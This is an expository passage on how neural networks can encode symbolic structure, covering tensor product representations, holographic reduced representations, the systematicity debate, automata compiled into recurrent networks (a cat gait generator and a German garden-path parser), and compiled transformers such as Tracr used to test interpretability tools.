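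A network can also skip calculating unbinding vectors and multiply by the role vector instead. If the role vectors are all at right angles to each other, this gives the correct filler, apart from its overall size. Otherwise, other fillers are mixed into the result. In the example, multiplying the grid for "cats chase dogs" by the subject vector (1, 0) gives (1, 1), an equal mixture of cats and dogs. Multiplying it by the object vector (1, 1) gives (1, 2), which is dogs with half as much cats mixed in.

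With randomly chosen roles of length 1, the average intrusion of one role into another is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of role units. By Smolensky's formula, it is about 0.08 for 100 role units, and the network can hold about 13 bindings before the intrusions add up to the size of the correct answer. He called this estimate very conservative, since errors in opposite directions partly cancel. He also saw an advantage in accuracy declining gradually as bindings are added. A tensor product network can take a fifth item and become slightly less accurate about all five, whereas a memory with four slots has no room for it. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* adds that unbinding can be highly accurate in practice even without independent roles.

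### Sentences inside sentences

Adding the codes for two sentences loses the information about which words belong together. The sum for "cats chase dogs" and "owls chase mice" is identical to the sum for "cats chase mice" and "owls chase dogs". To keep sentences apart, or to put one inside another, the designer has to bind again. In "Mary knows that cats chase dogs", "cats" is the subject of a clause that is itself the object of "knows", so the code for "cats" is the product of the vectors for cats, subject and object.

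Each level of embedding multiplies the number of units by the length of a role vector. If word vectors have 100 entries and role vectors have 10, one level of binding takes 1,000 units, two levels take 10,000, and four take a million. Smolensky acknowledged this "potentially prohibitive growth" and left controlling it to later work.

Tensor products make operations on whole structures simple. Smolensky proved that the basic operations on a branching tree, such as taking its left branch or joining two trees into one, are linear. A single layer of fixed weights can therefore carry out each of them, up to whatever depth the network has units for. Similarly, in the small example, replacing each row (*a*, *b*) of the grid with (*a*, *a* − *b*) swaps the subject and object of a sentence. The grid [[1, 0], [1, 1]] becomes [[1, 1], [1, 0]], so "cats chase dogs" becomes "dogs chase cats". This works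 for any nouns because it exchanges the two role vectors and leaves the fillers unchanged.

### Keeping the vectors the same size

*Holographic Reduced Representations* (Plate, 1995) avoided the growth by compressing the grid. The tensor product of two vectors with three entries has nine entries. Plate's operation, circular convolution, adds these in three groups of three, so the result has three entries again. If the vectors are (*c*₀, *c*₁, *c*₂) and (*x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂), the first entry of the result is *c*₀*x*₀ + *c*₁*x*₂ + *c*₂*x*₁. A bound pair is the same size as its parts, so a whole sentence can fill a role in another sentence without extra units.

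The compression loses information. To unbind a filler, one convolves the sentence vector with a rearranged copy of the role vector, but the result is the filler plus noise. The noise is manageable if the vectors are long and their entries are independent random numbers with an average of zero. Even so, the system needs a clean-up memory, which stores every vector it might have to produce and returns the one closest to the noisy result.

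Plate tested this with vectors of 512 entries. He encoded "Mark ate the fish" and asked for the one who ate. The result had a dot product of 0.62 with the vector for Mark, 0.47 with John and 0.41 with Paul, so the clean-up memory returned Mark. John and Paul scored highly because Plate had built all the people's vectors partly from a shared vector for "person". When he asked what John ate in the sentence "John ate", the best match was food, at 0.07. Such a weak match correctly suggests that the role is empty.

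He then put the first sentence inside another, "Hunger caused Mark to eat the fish". Asking directly for the eater gave Mark 0.27, Paul 0.23 and Luke 0.22, so the answer was right by a narrow margin. A safer method is to extract the clause, clean it up and then ask who ate, but this works only if the clean-up memory already contains "Mark ate the fish" as an item. With a new clause, the system has to store the clause first or use the noisy version. This weakens one of the main attractions of a symbolic code, that it should handle new combinations without extra work.

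Convolution also ignores order, so the agent of an object gets the same code as the object of an agent. Plate suggested giving each verb its own role vectors, or using a variant of convolution in which order matters.

Researchers now call schemes of this kind vector symbolic architectures. Another, binary spatter codes, uses long strings of bits and binds them with exclusive or, which undoes itself when applied twice. Patyk-Łońska, Czachor and Aerts, in *Holographic Reduced Representations and Binary Spatter Codes*, compared these two schemes with their own, which uses a different kind of vector multiplication. A designer who chooses a fixed-width scheme still knows the encoding formula, but can decode a state reliably only if it doesn't hold too much.

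### Whether the parts are really there

Fodor and McLaughlin (1991, first published 1990) argued in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* that Smolensky's solution doesn't work. A classical system can't hold the sentence "cats chase dogs" without also holding the word "cats", so a program can find the word and act on it. In the tensor product network, the four units hold 1, 0, 1 and 1, and the vector for cats is not active anywhere. Fodor and McLaughlin called such parts "imaginary". If the parts aren't present, they can't cause anything, so they can't explain why the network treats related sentences alike.

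The example partly supports them. The grid [[1, 0], [1, 1]] also results from binding a blend of cats and dogs, (1, 1), to the role (1, 0) and dogs to the role (0, 1). Only the way the rest of the network uses the four units favours the designer's way of dividing them up. If the next layer multiplies the grid by (1, −1) and (0, 1), it responds to cats as the subject and dogs as the object.

Smolensky wanted large numbers of units to satisfy many small constraints at once, with the symbol structure describing the information they process. He compared this to particle physics, where particles come in discrete kinds although their possible states form a continuous space. He had never wanted networks to work by finding symbols and moving them around, and he thought a network that merely implemented a symbol system would be just as brittle as that system. In a 1995 reply, he accepted that the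 symbol structure's constituents have no causal powers of their own but argued that they still explain the network's behaviour.

The rule that reverses sentences shows how this could be true. The causes are four activations and some fixed weights, which can be described completely without mentioning nouns. But to understand why the same weights reverse every sentence, we need to know that each grid is a sum of fillers multiplied by roles. That description also correctly predicts the result for untried nouns, which seems to be enough for an explanation. However, the symbolic reading fits only the beginning and end of the process. A symbolic program would copy out the two nouns and put them back in the opposite order, and the network has no states that correspond to those steps.

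According to Chalmers, the philosopher Tim van Gelder argued more generally that compositional thought doesn't require the parts to be present. He called classical structure "concatenative" because the code for the whole strings together the codes for its parts. Van Gelder thought it was enough to have reliable procedures for building the whole from its parts and for getting the parts back. Tensor products meet this condition, as do codes that turn a string of symbols into a single number.

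A classicist can respond that recovering the parts before using them is symbol processing with an extra step. Chalmers agreed, so he looked for a network that could use the structure without recovering the parts. He trained one network to compress 125 active sentences, such as "John loves Michael", and their 125 passive versions into patterns over 13 units. He then trained a second network on 75 of the pairs to convert the compressed active sentences directly into compressed passive ones. It converted all 50 remaining active sentences correctly, and a network trained to do the reverse was equally accurate.

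Chalmers's experiment refutes the claim that structure-sensitive processing needs explicit parts in its input, but the test was fairly easy. The compressing network had already learned all 250 sentences. Each position had only five possible words, so with 75 training sentences, the second network had almost certainly been trained on every word in every position. Marcus's copying network failed on a much harder kind of novelty, a digit that had never been 1 in training. The second network also had 13 hidden units, which may have separated the words internally. The experiment is good evidence that networks can handle structure non-classically, but it gives little reason to hope that we can read them, because the compressed code was learned in training and nobody had a formula for it.

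### Possible or necessary

Fodor and McLaughlin had a second objection, which would apply even if the parts were causes. They held that systematicity is a law of psychology, so a theory has to show why minds must be systematic, not just that they could be. Smolensky can wire a network that represents "John loves the girl" only if it also represents "the girl loves John". But the same architecture would let him wire a network that represents "John loves the girl" only if it also represents the last of the Mohicans. Hadley observed that if this objection is right, it probably defeats every existing connectionist system.

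Chalmers replied that this objection considered the wrong alternatives. A human brain with different wiring might not be systematic either, and this doesn't make human systematicity any less of a law. That depends on whether a normal brain would still become systematic if it grew up in different circumstances. Connectionists therefore need to identify a property that makes networks systematic and explain why development reliably produces it. He thought they had identified the property but had not explained its development, because psychologists still understood development very poorly.

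Fodor and McLaughlin's objection assumes that an architecture must itself guarantee systematicity. Classical architectures don't obviously do so. A computer can use a fixed list of sentences, like a phrase book, and a grammar can allow "John" as a subject but not as an object. To rule these out, a classicist has to assume that the mind's rules treat all noun phrases alike, just as a connectionist who favours tensor products has to assume that the mind uses the same vector for John in every role. Neither assumption follows from the architecture, so the objection seems to apply about equally to both sides. It matters much less to engineers, who can choose how their networks are wired.

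Few people changed sides in the debate over systematicity. *On being systematically connectionist* reports that no major classicist had conceded in print that connectionists had explained it in a non-classical way. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* argues that Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument fails, but that none of the proposed counterexamples, including those of Smolensky, van Gelder and Chalmers, refutes their conclusion.

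Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, accepted that connectionism is a theory of implementation but denied that this makes it irrelevant to psychology. Neurons are slow, and by one estimate the brain has time for only about 100 steps in a row in any mental process that takes less than a second. A program that adds two numbers by repeatedly taking 1 from the second and adding it to the first would need a million steps to add a million to a million, which most people can do in under a second. Even if the true limit is ten or a hundred times higher, it rules out this program as a theory of how people add. A network that only implements symbols can therefore still help to show which symbolic theories are wrong.

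## A gait generator and a parser compiled into recurrent networks

A tensor product determines how a network stores a sentence, but it doesn't supply the weights needed to process that sentence. Carmantini and colleagues devised a method that supplies both the encoding and the weights. It converts an automaton, an abstract machine that follows a table of rules, into a recurrent network, in which activity feeds back around a loop. Each pass around the loop carries out one step of the automaton. They used the method to build one network that generates the footfalls of a cat and another that parses ambiguous German sentences.

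### From a string to a point in a square

The recipe's first step is to write everything the machine must track as a single string with a dot in it. For a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, the string contains the symbols on the machine's tape, and the dot marks where the machine is reading. The machine's current state is an extra symbol just left of the dot. For a simpler machine that only reads its input, the state is to the left of the dot and the unread input is to the right.

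At each step, the machine replaces a few symbols next to the dot and may then move the dot. Cristopher Moore showed in the early 1990s that this kind of rewriting can imitate any Turing machine. His version replaces each symbol with exactly one other symbol. Carmantini and colleagues allowed replacements of any length and called the result a versatile shift. In their example, the first rule replaces "o.r" with "a.n", which turns "wo.rd" into "wa.nd". The second replaces "a.n" with "on.dere" and moves the dot one place to the left, giving "wo.ndered". One step of a versatile shift can therefore match one step of many different automata, including some that a Turing machine would need several steps to imitate.

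The next stage, Gödel encoding, turns each half of the string into a number between 0 and 1. The designer numbers the *g* symbols of the alphabet from 0 to *g* − 1 and uses these numbers as digits in base *g*. If *d*₁ is the symbol nearest the dot and γ(*d*₁) is its number, the code for one half is

γ(*d*₁)/*g* + γ(*d*₂)/*g*² + γ(*d*₃)/*g*³ + …

For example, if a is 0 and b is 1, then "abba" followed only by a's has the code 0/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 0/16 = 0.375. The left half is read backwards from the dot, so the symbol nearest the dot counts most on both sides. The two codes are the coordinates *x* and *y* of a point in a square with sides of length 1.

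Rewriting the string is now arithmetic. Removing the first symbol means multiplying the code by *g* and subtracting that symbol's number. For example, removing the first "a" from "abba" turns 0.375 into 0.75, the code for "bba". Adding a symbol at the front means adding its number to the code and then dividing by *g*. The right multiplication and addition depend only on the symbols near the dot, and all strings that share those symbols lie in the same rectangle of the square. The machine's whole table therefore becomes a map that is linear plus a constant within each rectangle and changes abruptly at the edges. Carmantini and colleagues call this a nonlinear dynamical automaton.

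Peter beim Graben, one of the four, had worked with such maps for years. *Implementing Turing Machines in Dynamic Field Architectures* (2012) gives the blank symbol the number 0, so a finished machine comes to rest at the corner (0, 0). *Universal neural field computation* (2013) distinguishes the rectangles, or macrostates, from the points, or microstates. The group's first attempt at a network, *Turing Computation with Recurrent Artificial Neural Networks* (2015), used Gödel codes for Turing machines. The versatile shift extended the method to other automata.

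### Data, control and operations

The network has three layers. The first holds the data in just two units, whose activations are *x* and *y*.

The second layer determines which rectangle contains the point. It has a threshold unit for each column of rectangles, which turns on when *x* reaches the column's left edge, and a similar unit for each row. If *x* is in the third column, the first three column units are on. Each excites its own column and inhibits the previous column by the same amount, so only the third column stays excited.

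The third layer has two units for each rectangle, one to calculate the new *x* and one the new *y*. A constant inhibition, *h*, normally keeps them all off. The correct column cancels half of this inhibition and the correct row cancels the other half, so only the pair belonging to the current rectangle can respond. This pair does the multiplication and addition for its rectangle and sends the results back to the first layer.

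A reader can tell which rule the network is applying by finding the pair that is not inhibited. Tensor products let a reader decode what a network stores, and this design also gives each rule its own place.

### Walking and galloping

In 1966 Shik, Severin and Orlovsky stimulated the midbrain of a cat whose higher brain regions had no control over its movements. As they increased the current, the cat walked, then trotted, then galloped. Carmantini and colleagues modelled the walk and the gallop. They numbered the left hind leg 1, the right hind leg 2, the left foreleg 3 and the right foreleg 4. The legs touch the ground in the order 1, 3, 2, 4 in a walk and 1, 2, 3, 4 in a gallop.

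The automaton has one state per leg and two input symbols, for low and high stimulation. With four states, the Gödel codes are multiples of 0.25.

| State | *x* | Next state under low stimulation | Change in *x* | Next state under high stimulation | Change in *x* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| q1 | 0 | q3 | +0.5 | q2 | +0.25 |
| q2 | 0.25 | q4 | +0.5 | q3 | +0.25 |
| q3 | 0.5 | q2 | −0.25 | q4 | +0.25 |
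| q4 | 0.75 | q1 | −0.75 | q1 | −0.75 |

The experimenter sets *y* directly. Values below 0.5 count as low stimulation and values from 0.5 upwards count as high.

Suppose the network is in q1 and *y* is 0.2. The column units have thresholds of 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, so only the first is on. The row units have thresholds of 0 and 0.5, so only the first is on. The *x*-unit for q1 under low stimulation receives 0 from the data layer, a constant 0.5, −4 from the inhibition, 2 from its column and 2 from its row. The total is 0.5, which is the code for q3. Every unit outside this rectangle receives at most 2 to offset the inhibition, so an inhibition of 4 is strong enough to keep it off.

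If the experimenter gradually raises *y*, the network keeps walking until *y* reaches 0.5 and then suddenly gallops. Carmantini and colleagues present this as an advantage of understanding a network completely, because that understanding let them add a continuous control to a machine that had only two input symbols. They compare the switch to the sudden transitions in traditional coupled-oscillator models of gait. But the switch happens at 0.5 only because two symbols divide the range into equal halves, and both leg sequences were in the table from the start. Building such a network is a promising way to design controllers for walking robots, which was one of their aims, but it provides little evidence about how cats walk and gallop.

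It also lacks one of the main attractions of biological rhythm generators, their ability to settle back into rhythm after a disturbance. Every rule in the network adds a constant to *x* without shrinking it, so a small error in *x* persists and later errors add to it. Carmantini and colleagues accept that a satisfactory controller would need to run in continuous time.

Because we know what each unit does, we can predict the effects of damage. If we silence the pair for q1 under low stimulation, the data layer receives 0 as the new *x*. Since 0 is the code for q1, the network should get stuck on leg 1 when walking but gallop normally. Removing the *x*-unit for q4 under low stimulation should not affect the sequence, because that unit sends the code for q1, which is 0, and a missing unit also sends 0. Someone who removed units one at a time to see what they do might miss the rule that takes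 q4 to q1, although it would show up if the designer had numbered the states differently.

### The cost in units

If *a* strings can appear in the part of the left half that the rules examine, and *b* strings in the corresponding part of the right half, the network needs

2 + *a* + *b* + 2*ab* + 1

units. The 2 is for the data layer, *a* + *b* for the control layer and 2*ab* for the operations, and the last unit is always on and supplies the constants. The gait network has *a* = 4 and *b* = 2, so it should have 25 units. Carmantini and colleagues give 22 in one place and 24 in another. The formula that Carmantini (2017), in *Dynamical Systems Theory for Transparent Symbolic Computation in Neuronal Networks*, uses leaves out the always-on unit, which explains the 24. The 22 matches the control and operation units alone.

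By the same formula, a universal computer needs surprisingly few units. Marvin Minsky's universal Turing machine of 1962, which can run any program written on its tape, has seven states and four tape symbols. Its rules depend on the state and one tape symbol on the left, which together have 28 combinations, and on one tape symbol on the right. The network therefore needs 259 units. A six-state machine that Turlough Neary and Damien Woods published in 2009 needs 223.

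In the 1990s, Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved that recurrent networks whose weights are fractions can simulate any Turing machine. Their network for Minsky's machine has 886 units. Comparing unit counts slightly favors the newer design, because Siegelmann and Sontag did not use sharp thresholds. Two units with gradual responses can replace one threshold unit if there are gaps between the codes. Replacing all 32 threshold units this way would bring the newer design's total to 291, still less than a third of 886.

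The number of units grows with the product *ab*, so larger rule tables need much larger networks. With ten symbols and rules that depend on two symbols on each side of the dot, *a* and *b* are both 100 and the network needs 20,203 units. The operations layer is essentially a lookup table, so even a rule that doesn't depend on the input symbol needs a separate copy for every symbol that might appear there.

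However, this table covers only the symbols near the dot, and the rest of the string can be anything. Carmantini built a 44-unit network that checks whether a string contains an even number of 1s. He decoded the two data units after every step and recovered the full history of the Turing machine the network simulates, including the tape's contents. The same units handle longer strings without any new rules. The decoding therefore uses an explicit map and extends to untried strings, at least while the two units' values are precise enough.

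### A parser that can change its strategy

In German, "sah sie den Schmuggler" means "she saw the smuggler", but "sah sie der Schmuggler" means "the smuggler saw her". Readers tend to assume that "sie" is the subject, so the second sentence misleads them until they reach "der", which marks the smuggler as the subject. Linguists call sentences like the second one garden-path sentences. Scalp recordings show a positive voltage shift, known as the P600, about 600 milliseconds after the word that reveals the mistake. Stefan Frisch, beim Graben and Matthias Schlesewsky found this effect with German sentences of this type in 2004.

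Carmantini and colleagues reduced these sentences to two symbols, s for subject and o for object, and built a parser from five automata. One parses subject-first sentences, and another parses object-first sentences. A diagnosis machine checks whether the parser has made progress since the previous step. If it hasn't, a strategy machine activates a repair rule, which reverses the expected order, and then switches to the object-first parser.

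In the table below, the symbols to the left of the dot are what the parser expects, with the next one closest to the dot. The symbols on the right are the remaining input. S stands for a whole sentence.

| Step | Subject first | Object first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | S.so | S.os |
| 2 | os.so | os.os |
| 3 | o.o | os.os |
| 4 | finished | so.os |
| 5 | | s.s |
| 6 | | finished |

With the object-first sentence, the parser expects a subject at step 2 but finds an object. The diagnosis machine detects that nothing changes at step 3, and the repair produces the new expectation at step 4. The parser then matches both symbols.

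The complete network has 266 units. By the formula, the two parsers together use 62 of them and the diagnosis machine uses 112. Diagnosis takes many units because the machine compares a stored symbol with the current one. A programmer would write this comparison as a single instruction, but the network needs a separate pair of units for every combination of the two symbols.

The parser shows that several readable networks can be wired together without making it hard to follow what each one is doing. But the versatile shift had no way for one machine to call another, so Carmantini and colleagues reused the inhibition mechanism from the control layer and left the theory for later. They also supplied all the psychological assumptions: that readers try the subject interpretation first, that readers diagnose and repair mistakes, and how the repair works. Building the network made these assumptions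 precise but didn't test them.

### The simulated brain signal

To compare the parser with brain recordings, Carmantini and colleagues averaged the activation of all its units at each step. They ran 100 trials for each of the two sentence types, adding random symbols after the meaningful part of the input each time. This changed the starting numbers slightly but left the sentence intact. They acknowledged that stronger noise would have prevented the network from working. The trials therefore provide some variation to average over, but they don't show that the parser tolerates noise.

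The average activation for the garden-path sentence rose well above that for the ordinary sentence at the repair step and stayed higher until the parser finished. This resembles the P600 in that extra activity accompanies reanalysis. But Carmantini and colleagues compared the two only qualitatively and said the model was too simple for anything more. The network's time steps don't correspond to any number of milliseconds. The garden-path sentence also takes two more steps, so many models would show prolonged activity.

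Three of the four authors later found a more basic problem with the measure. In *Invariants for neural automata* (2023), Uria-Albizuri, Carmantini and colleagues pointed out that the average activation depends on how the symbols are numbered, which is arbitrary. In the gait network, *x* is 0 when the cat puts down leg 1. If the designer had numbered the states in reverse, *x* would be 0.75 at the same moment, although the machine would be doing the same thing. The researchers tested this with a 72-unit network that parses "the dog chased the cat" as a noun phrase, a verb and another noun phrase. When they renumbered the symbols, the average activation changed over time in a very different way.

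They then proved which measures are unaffected by renumbering. With a three-letter alphabet, renumbering can turn "abb" into "acc", "baa", "bcc", "caa" or "cbb", but never into "aba". It preserves the pattern of equality, that is, which positions hold the same symbol. A measure is unaffected only if it gives the same value to all strings with the same pattern. Uria-Albizuri and colleagues constructed such a measure, and it gave identical results for both numberings of their parser.

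This makes the simulated P600 hard to interpret. The two extra steps don't depend on the numbering, so some late difference between the sentences would probably remain under another numbering, but the height of the peak might change a great deal. A researcher who wants to correlate these networks with brain data therefore has to justify a particular numbering or use one of the safe measures, which can't tell a noun phrase from a verb. As Uria-Albizuri and colleagues note, none of this matters to someone who only wants to build a working machine. For decoding, it is enough to know which numbering the designer used.

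### Noise and the length of strings

Near the edges of the rectangles, a tiny error in a Gödel code can change almost every symbol it decodes to. With two letters, for example, "b" followed by endless a's has the code 0.5, but a number very slightly below 0.5 decodes as "a" followed by a long run of b's. Carmantini's thesis describes the network as extremely sensitive to noise near these edges.

In the gait network, every state sits exactly on an edge of its rectangle. If an error reduces *x* from 0.5 to 0.499, the control layer treats q3 as q2, and the walk goes 1, 2, 4, missing a foreleg. An error of the same size in the other direction would do no immediate harm. For this automaton, the designer could avoid the problem by placing each state in the middle of its rectangle.

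Longer strings are harder to protect from errors, because each time the machine removes a symbol it multiplies the code, and any error in it, by *g*. With a four-symbol alphabet, removing ten symbols in a row makes an error about a million times larger.

Siegelmann and Sontag's solution was a Cantor encoding, which leaves gaps between the codes, and Carmantini and colleagues say their network could use it too. For a two-letter alphabet, one such code writes strings in base 3 using only the digits 0 and 2. Strings that start with the first letter then have codes of at most 1/3, and the others have codes of at least 2/3. With the threshold at 0.5, the network reads the first symbol correctly if the error is smaller than 1/6. But the error now triples with each symbol removed, so an error of 0.01 could still make the network misread the fourth symbol.

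The gaps also use up precision, which is already scarce. A number with 24 bits of precision, a common standard in computing, can hold only 12 symbols from a four-letter alphabet, because each symbol needs two bits. A number with 53 bits, the next common standard, can hold 26. For a two-letter alphabet, 24 bits can hold 24 symbols in a plain Gödel code but only 15 in the base-3 code.

The 259-unit universal computer uses four tape symbols, so with 24-bit numbers it would have room for about 12 symbols to the right of the dot and 10 to the left. It is universal only if its two data units can hold numbers of unlimited precision. Every real computer has limited memory, but people can extend an ordinary computer's memory by adding more components of the same kind. This network would need more precise components, which are much harder to make in electronics and seem implausible in neurons.

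### Two numbers as a distributed code

Carmantini and colleagues describe their symbolic data as distributed and their operations as localised. The operations are clearly localised, but it is doubtful that the data are distributed. Each data unit helps represent many symbols, but no symbol is spread over many units, so if one of the two units fails, half the data disappears.

They regard Gödel encoding as a one-dimensional relative of the tensor product. Each symbol's number is a filler, and the fractions 1/*g*, 1/*g*² and so on are the roles. The code multiplies each filler by its role and adds the results. But these roles are plain numbers, so each is a multiple of the others, and no unbinding vector can separate them. The symbols can be separated only because each filler is a whole number smaller than *g*, and the network needs thresholds to do this.

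As a result, averaging two Gödel codes doesn't produce a mixture of their strings. With a two-letter alphabet, "aa" has the code 0 and "ba" has the code 0.5. Their average, 0.25, is the code for "ab", which is no more like a mixture of the two than any other string. If the same strings were encoded as tensor products, their average would unbind to an equal mixture of a and b in the first position and a in the second. The gait generator and the parser therefore have the brittleness that Smolensky wanted to avoid, and under noise they are more brittle than the automata they copy.

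### Reading rules from learned weights

Carmantini and colleagues claim that their networks have an advantage over eliminative connectionism because they need no training. They need none only because someone has already written the rules. Writing them is easy for a cat's gait and manageable for two sentence patterns, but nobody has a complete rule table for English. Pinker and Prince's remark about hand-wired networks applies here too, since the rules explain why the network has its weights.

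A more ambitious idea was to let a network learn its rules and then read them from its weights. Most of the weights are the same for any automaton of a given size, so the network would only need to learn the multiplications and additions in the operations layer, which depend on the rules. If it learned a multiplier of 1 and a constant of 0.5 for q1 under low stimulation, a reader could translate this as "go to q3".

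Carmantini and colleagues left this for future work, which faces two obstacles. The first is that backpropagation needs small changes in the weights to cause small changes in the output. At the edge of a rectangle, a tiny change can select a different rule, so the usual methods don't readily apply.

The second obstacle would remain even if training worked. A learned constant of 0.6 would also take the network from q1 into the rectangle for q3, and the correct leg would move. But it would leave *x* at 0.6 instead of 0.5, and the extra 0.1 doesn't correspond to anything in the rule table. A learned multiplier of 0.9 wouldn't correspond to adding or removing symbols. Someone would have to decide how to round such values, or restrict training to values that have a translation.

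In his thesis, Carmantini suggests replacing Gödel codes with tensor products, in which similar structures have similar vectors and small errors have small effects. This could make training possible and reduce the problem with noise. However, the number of units a tensor product needs grows rapidly as structures become more deeply nested. A Gödel code avoids this growth by packing everything into the digits of two numbers.

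## Compiled transformers as tests for interpretability tools

Carmantini and colleagues compiled automata into a recurrent network of their own design. A compiler called Tracr does something similar for transformers, the networks behind today's large language models. Its designers built it mainly to test the tools researchers use to interpret trained networks. Because a compiled network's mechanism is known, researchers can check whether a tool finds it.

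### Attention and the residual stream

A transformer receives a sequence of tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single characters. For each position, it keeps a vector called the residual stream. Each layer reads this vector and adds its results to it, so later layers can use the results of earlier ones.

A transformer alternates between two types of layer. An attention layer moves information between positions. It calculates a query vector and a key vector for each position, and the dot product of one position's query with another's key determines how much the first takes from the second. Softmax turns these dot products into weights that add up to 1, which the layer uses to average information across positions. Most attention layers have several heads, each doing this separately. The other type, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), is an ordinary network with one hidden layer. It processes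 each position separately.

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP, a small programming language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. A program starts with two sequences, the tokens and their positions. Elementwise operations, such as checking whether each token is "x", treat every item separately, like an MLP. The "select" operation compares every pair of positions and produces a grid of yes-or-no answers, like an attention pattern. The "aggregate" operation then averages the selected items for each row of the grid, like an attention head.

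RASP has no loops that depend on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. *Spec2Weights* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) reports that a later compiler, ALTA, adds loops. Weiss and colleagues wrote programs in RASP for sorting, counting and matching brackets. They didn't expect anyone to write a good language model in it, since nobody can do that in other programming languages.

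They also trained transformers on some of the same tasks. One network, trained to match both the right answers and the program's attention patterns, reached 99.9% accuracy on a counting task, and its attention was much like the program's. But the resemblance varied across trained networks, and for reversing a string it was only partial, as *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024) notes. A RASP program is therefore only a guess about how a trained network does the same task.

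### From a program to weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár et al., 2023) describes a compiler that writes a known program into a transformer's weights, so researchers don't have to guess what the network computes. The compiler lists the program's operations and the values each can produce, translates each operation into a ready-made MLP or attention block, and arranges the blocks in layers so that every result is available before a later block uses it. Each variable gets its own dimensions of the residual stream, orthogonal to those of every other variable. A variable with a fixed set of values, such as the current token, has one dimension per value. A numerical variable has a single dimension, and the activation along it is the variable's value.

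Their main example calculates, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". For "x a c x" it returns 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. The residual stream has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input, including the tokens, the positions and a constant 1. The other two hold the variables is_x and frac_prevs.

| Layer | Operation in the program | What it writes for "x a c x" |
|---|---|---|
| First attention | none | nothing |
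| First MLP | check whether each token is "x" | is_x: 1, 0, 0, 1 |
| Second attention | select the positions so far and average is_x over them | frac_prevs: 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 |
| Second MLP | none | nothing |

At the third position, for example, the second attention layer gives each of the first three positions a weight of 1/3, so it averages 1, 0 and 0 to get 1/3. Softmax can't produce weights of exactly zero, so Tracr multiplies the attention scores by 100, which makes the weight on unselected positions negligible. The two idle layers exist only because the architecture always pairs an attention layer with an MLP.

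This network does well on the tests for a symbolic reading. The encoding map is explicit, and the layers follow the program's steps. We can also predict the effect of an edit, such as changing is_x at the second position from 0 to 1 just after the first MLP, which should make the output 1, 1, 2/3, 3/4. The reading holds for every sequence of the listed tokens up to a set length, but a new token or a longer sequence requires recompiling. By contrast, a tensor product code can take a new word without changing its weights.

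The same network shows how a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a feature from a network's hidden states, could mislead researchers. After the first MLP, both the original token dimension and is_x encode whether a token is "x". A probe could predict this perfectly from either, but only is_x still affects the output. Lindner and colleagues proposed testing probes on compiled networks for this sort of reason, although their own experiments were about compression.

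### Squeezing a compiled network

Trained networks rarely keep every variable in its own dimension. To see what happens when dimensions are scarce, Lindner and colleagues froze the compiled layers and trained a single matrix that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions. Layers write through this matrix and read through its transpose. They trained the matrix for both correct answers and layer outputs close to those of the original network.

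The "x"-counting network shrank from 14 dimensions to 6 with almost no loss of accuracy. In a version with 8 dimensions, the variables the program uses (the token "x", is_x and frac_prevs) mostly kept separate dimensions. The compression matrix discarded the tokens "a", "b" and "c", which the program does not distinguish from one another. It stored the position variables, only one of which is on at a time, in superposition. Principal component analysis with 8 components was worse at preserving the information the program uses. Anyone who has the matrix can still decode the compressed network, though no longer by looking at one unit at a time.

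Compression worked less well in the other case, a network that sorts numbers by working out each one's target position. Lindner and colleagues' compressed version still sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original's. The original used a separate dimension for each possible target position, while the compressed network apparently stored the position as a single number. That number is still readable as a symbol, but the compiler's labels no longer described the network correctly, even though it had been trained to imitate the labelled version layer by layer. A researcher who checked only the answers would have kept using the wrong labels.

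### Networks trained to carry a known circuit

Compiled networks may be too unlike ordinary ones to be good tests of interpretability tools. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, pointed out that most of a Tracr network's weights and activations are zero and that it has no superposition, so a tool tuned on such networks might fail on ordinary ones. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, add that these weights are readable because of the compiler, not because of anything the network learned. Lindner and colleagues largely agreed, and advised treating success on compiled networks as a minimum requirement.

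Gupta and colleagues responded by training new transformers to implement the compiled circuits. *CircuitKIT* (2026) defines a circuit as the set of attention heads, MLPs and connections between them that causes a specific behaviour. The designer matches each component of the Tracr network to a component of a larger transformer. Both networks then process the same input, but with the activations of a matched component replaced by those from another input. For example, the input might be "x a c x", with the first MLP's output taken from "a a c x". The compiled network then outputs 0, 0, 0, 1/4, and training moves the new network's output towards those values.

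This lets components outside the circuit contribute to the answer. To prevent that, Gupta and colleagues also swapped the activations of those components and penalised any change in the answer. They called the method strict interchange intervention training.

Their 16 main networks passed both swap tests on all the validation data, and the weights Gupta and colleagues examined were distributed much like those of an ordinary trained network. However, when they set activations to zero instead of swapping them, components outside the circuit did affect the answers. They thought this might mean that the circuits are not entirely true, but many researchers consider zeroing an unreliable test.

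InterpBench has grown to 86 networks. Many of the additions use programs from TracrBench, Hannes Thurnherr and Jérémy Scheurer's 2024 collection of RASP programs written by a language model. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) set aside 48 of the networks because they had the same circuits as 8 others, so the collection is less varied than its size suggests. Training a network to carry a chosen symbolic structure is also evidently much harder than compiling one. When Tan and colleagues tried the training method on 30 more TracrBench programs, the trained network failed to reproduce the program's behaviour in 21 cases, and one program took too long to compile.

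### How much of the circuit the tools find

Tan and colleagues then reran five existing circuit-finding tools on 16 networks with known circuits. The tools differ in how they decide which connections matter:

- ACDC works backwards from the output. It replaces the signal on each connection with the signal from a different input, and discards the connection if the output barely changes.
- Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates these effects for all connections at once from gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes. A variant, EAP-IG, averages gradients taken at several points between the two inputs.
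- Subnetwork probing trains a mask that removes as much of the network as possible while preserving its behaviour. One version masks connections and the other masks whole components.

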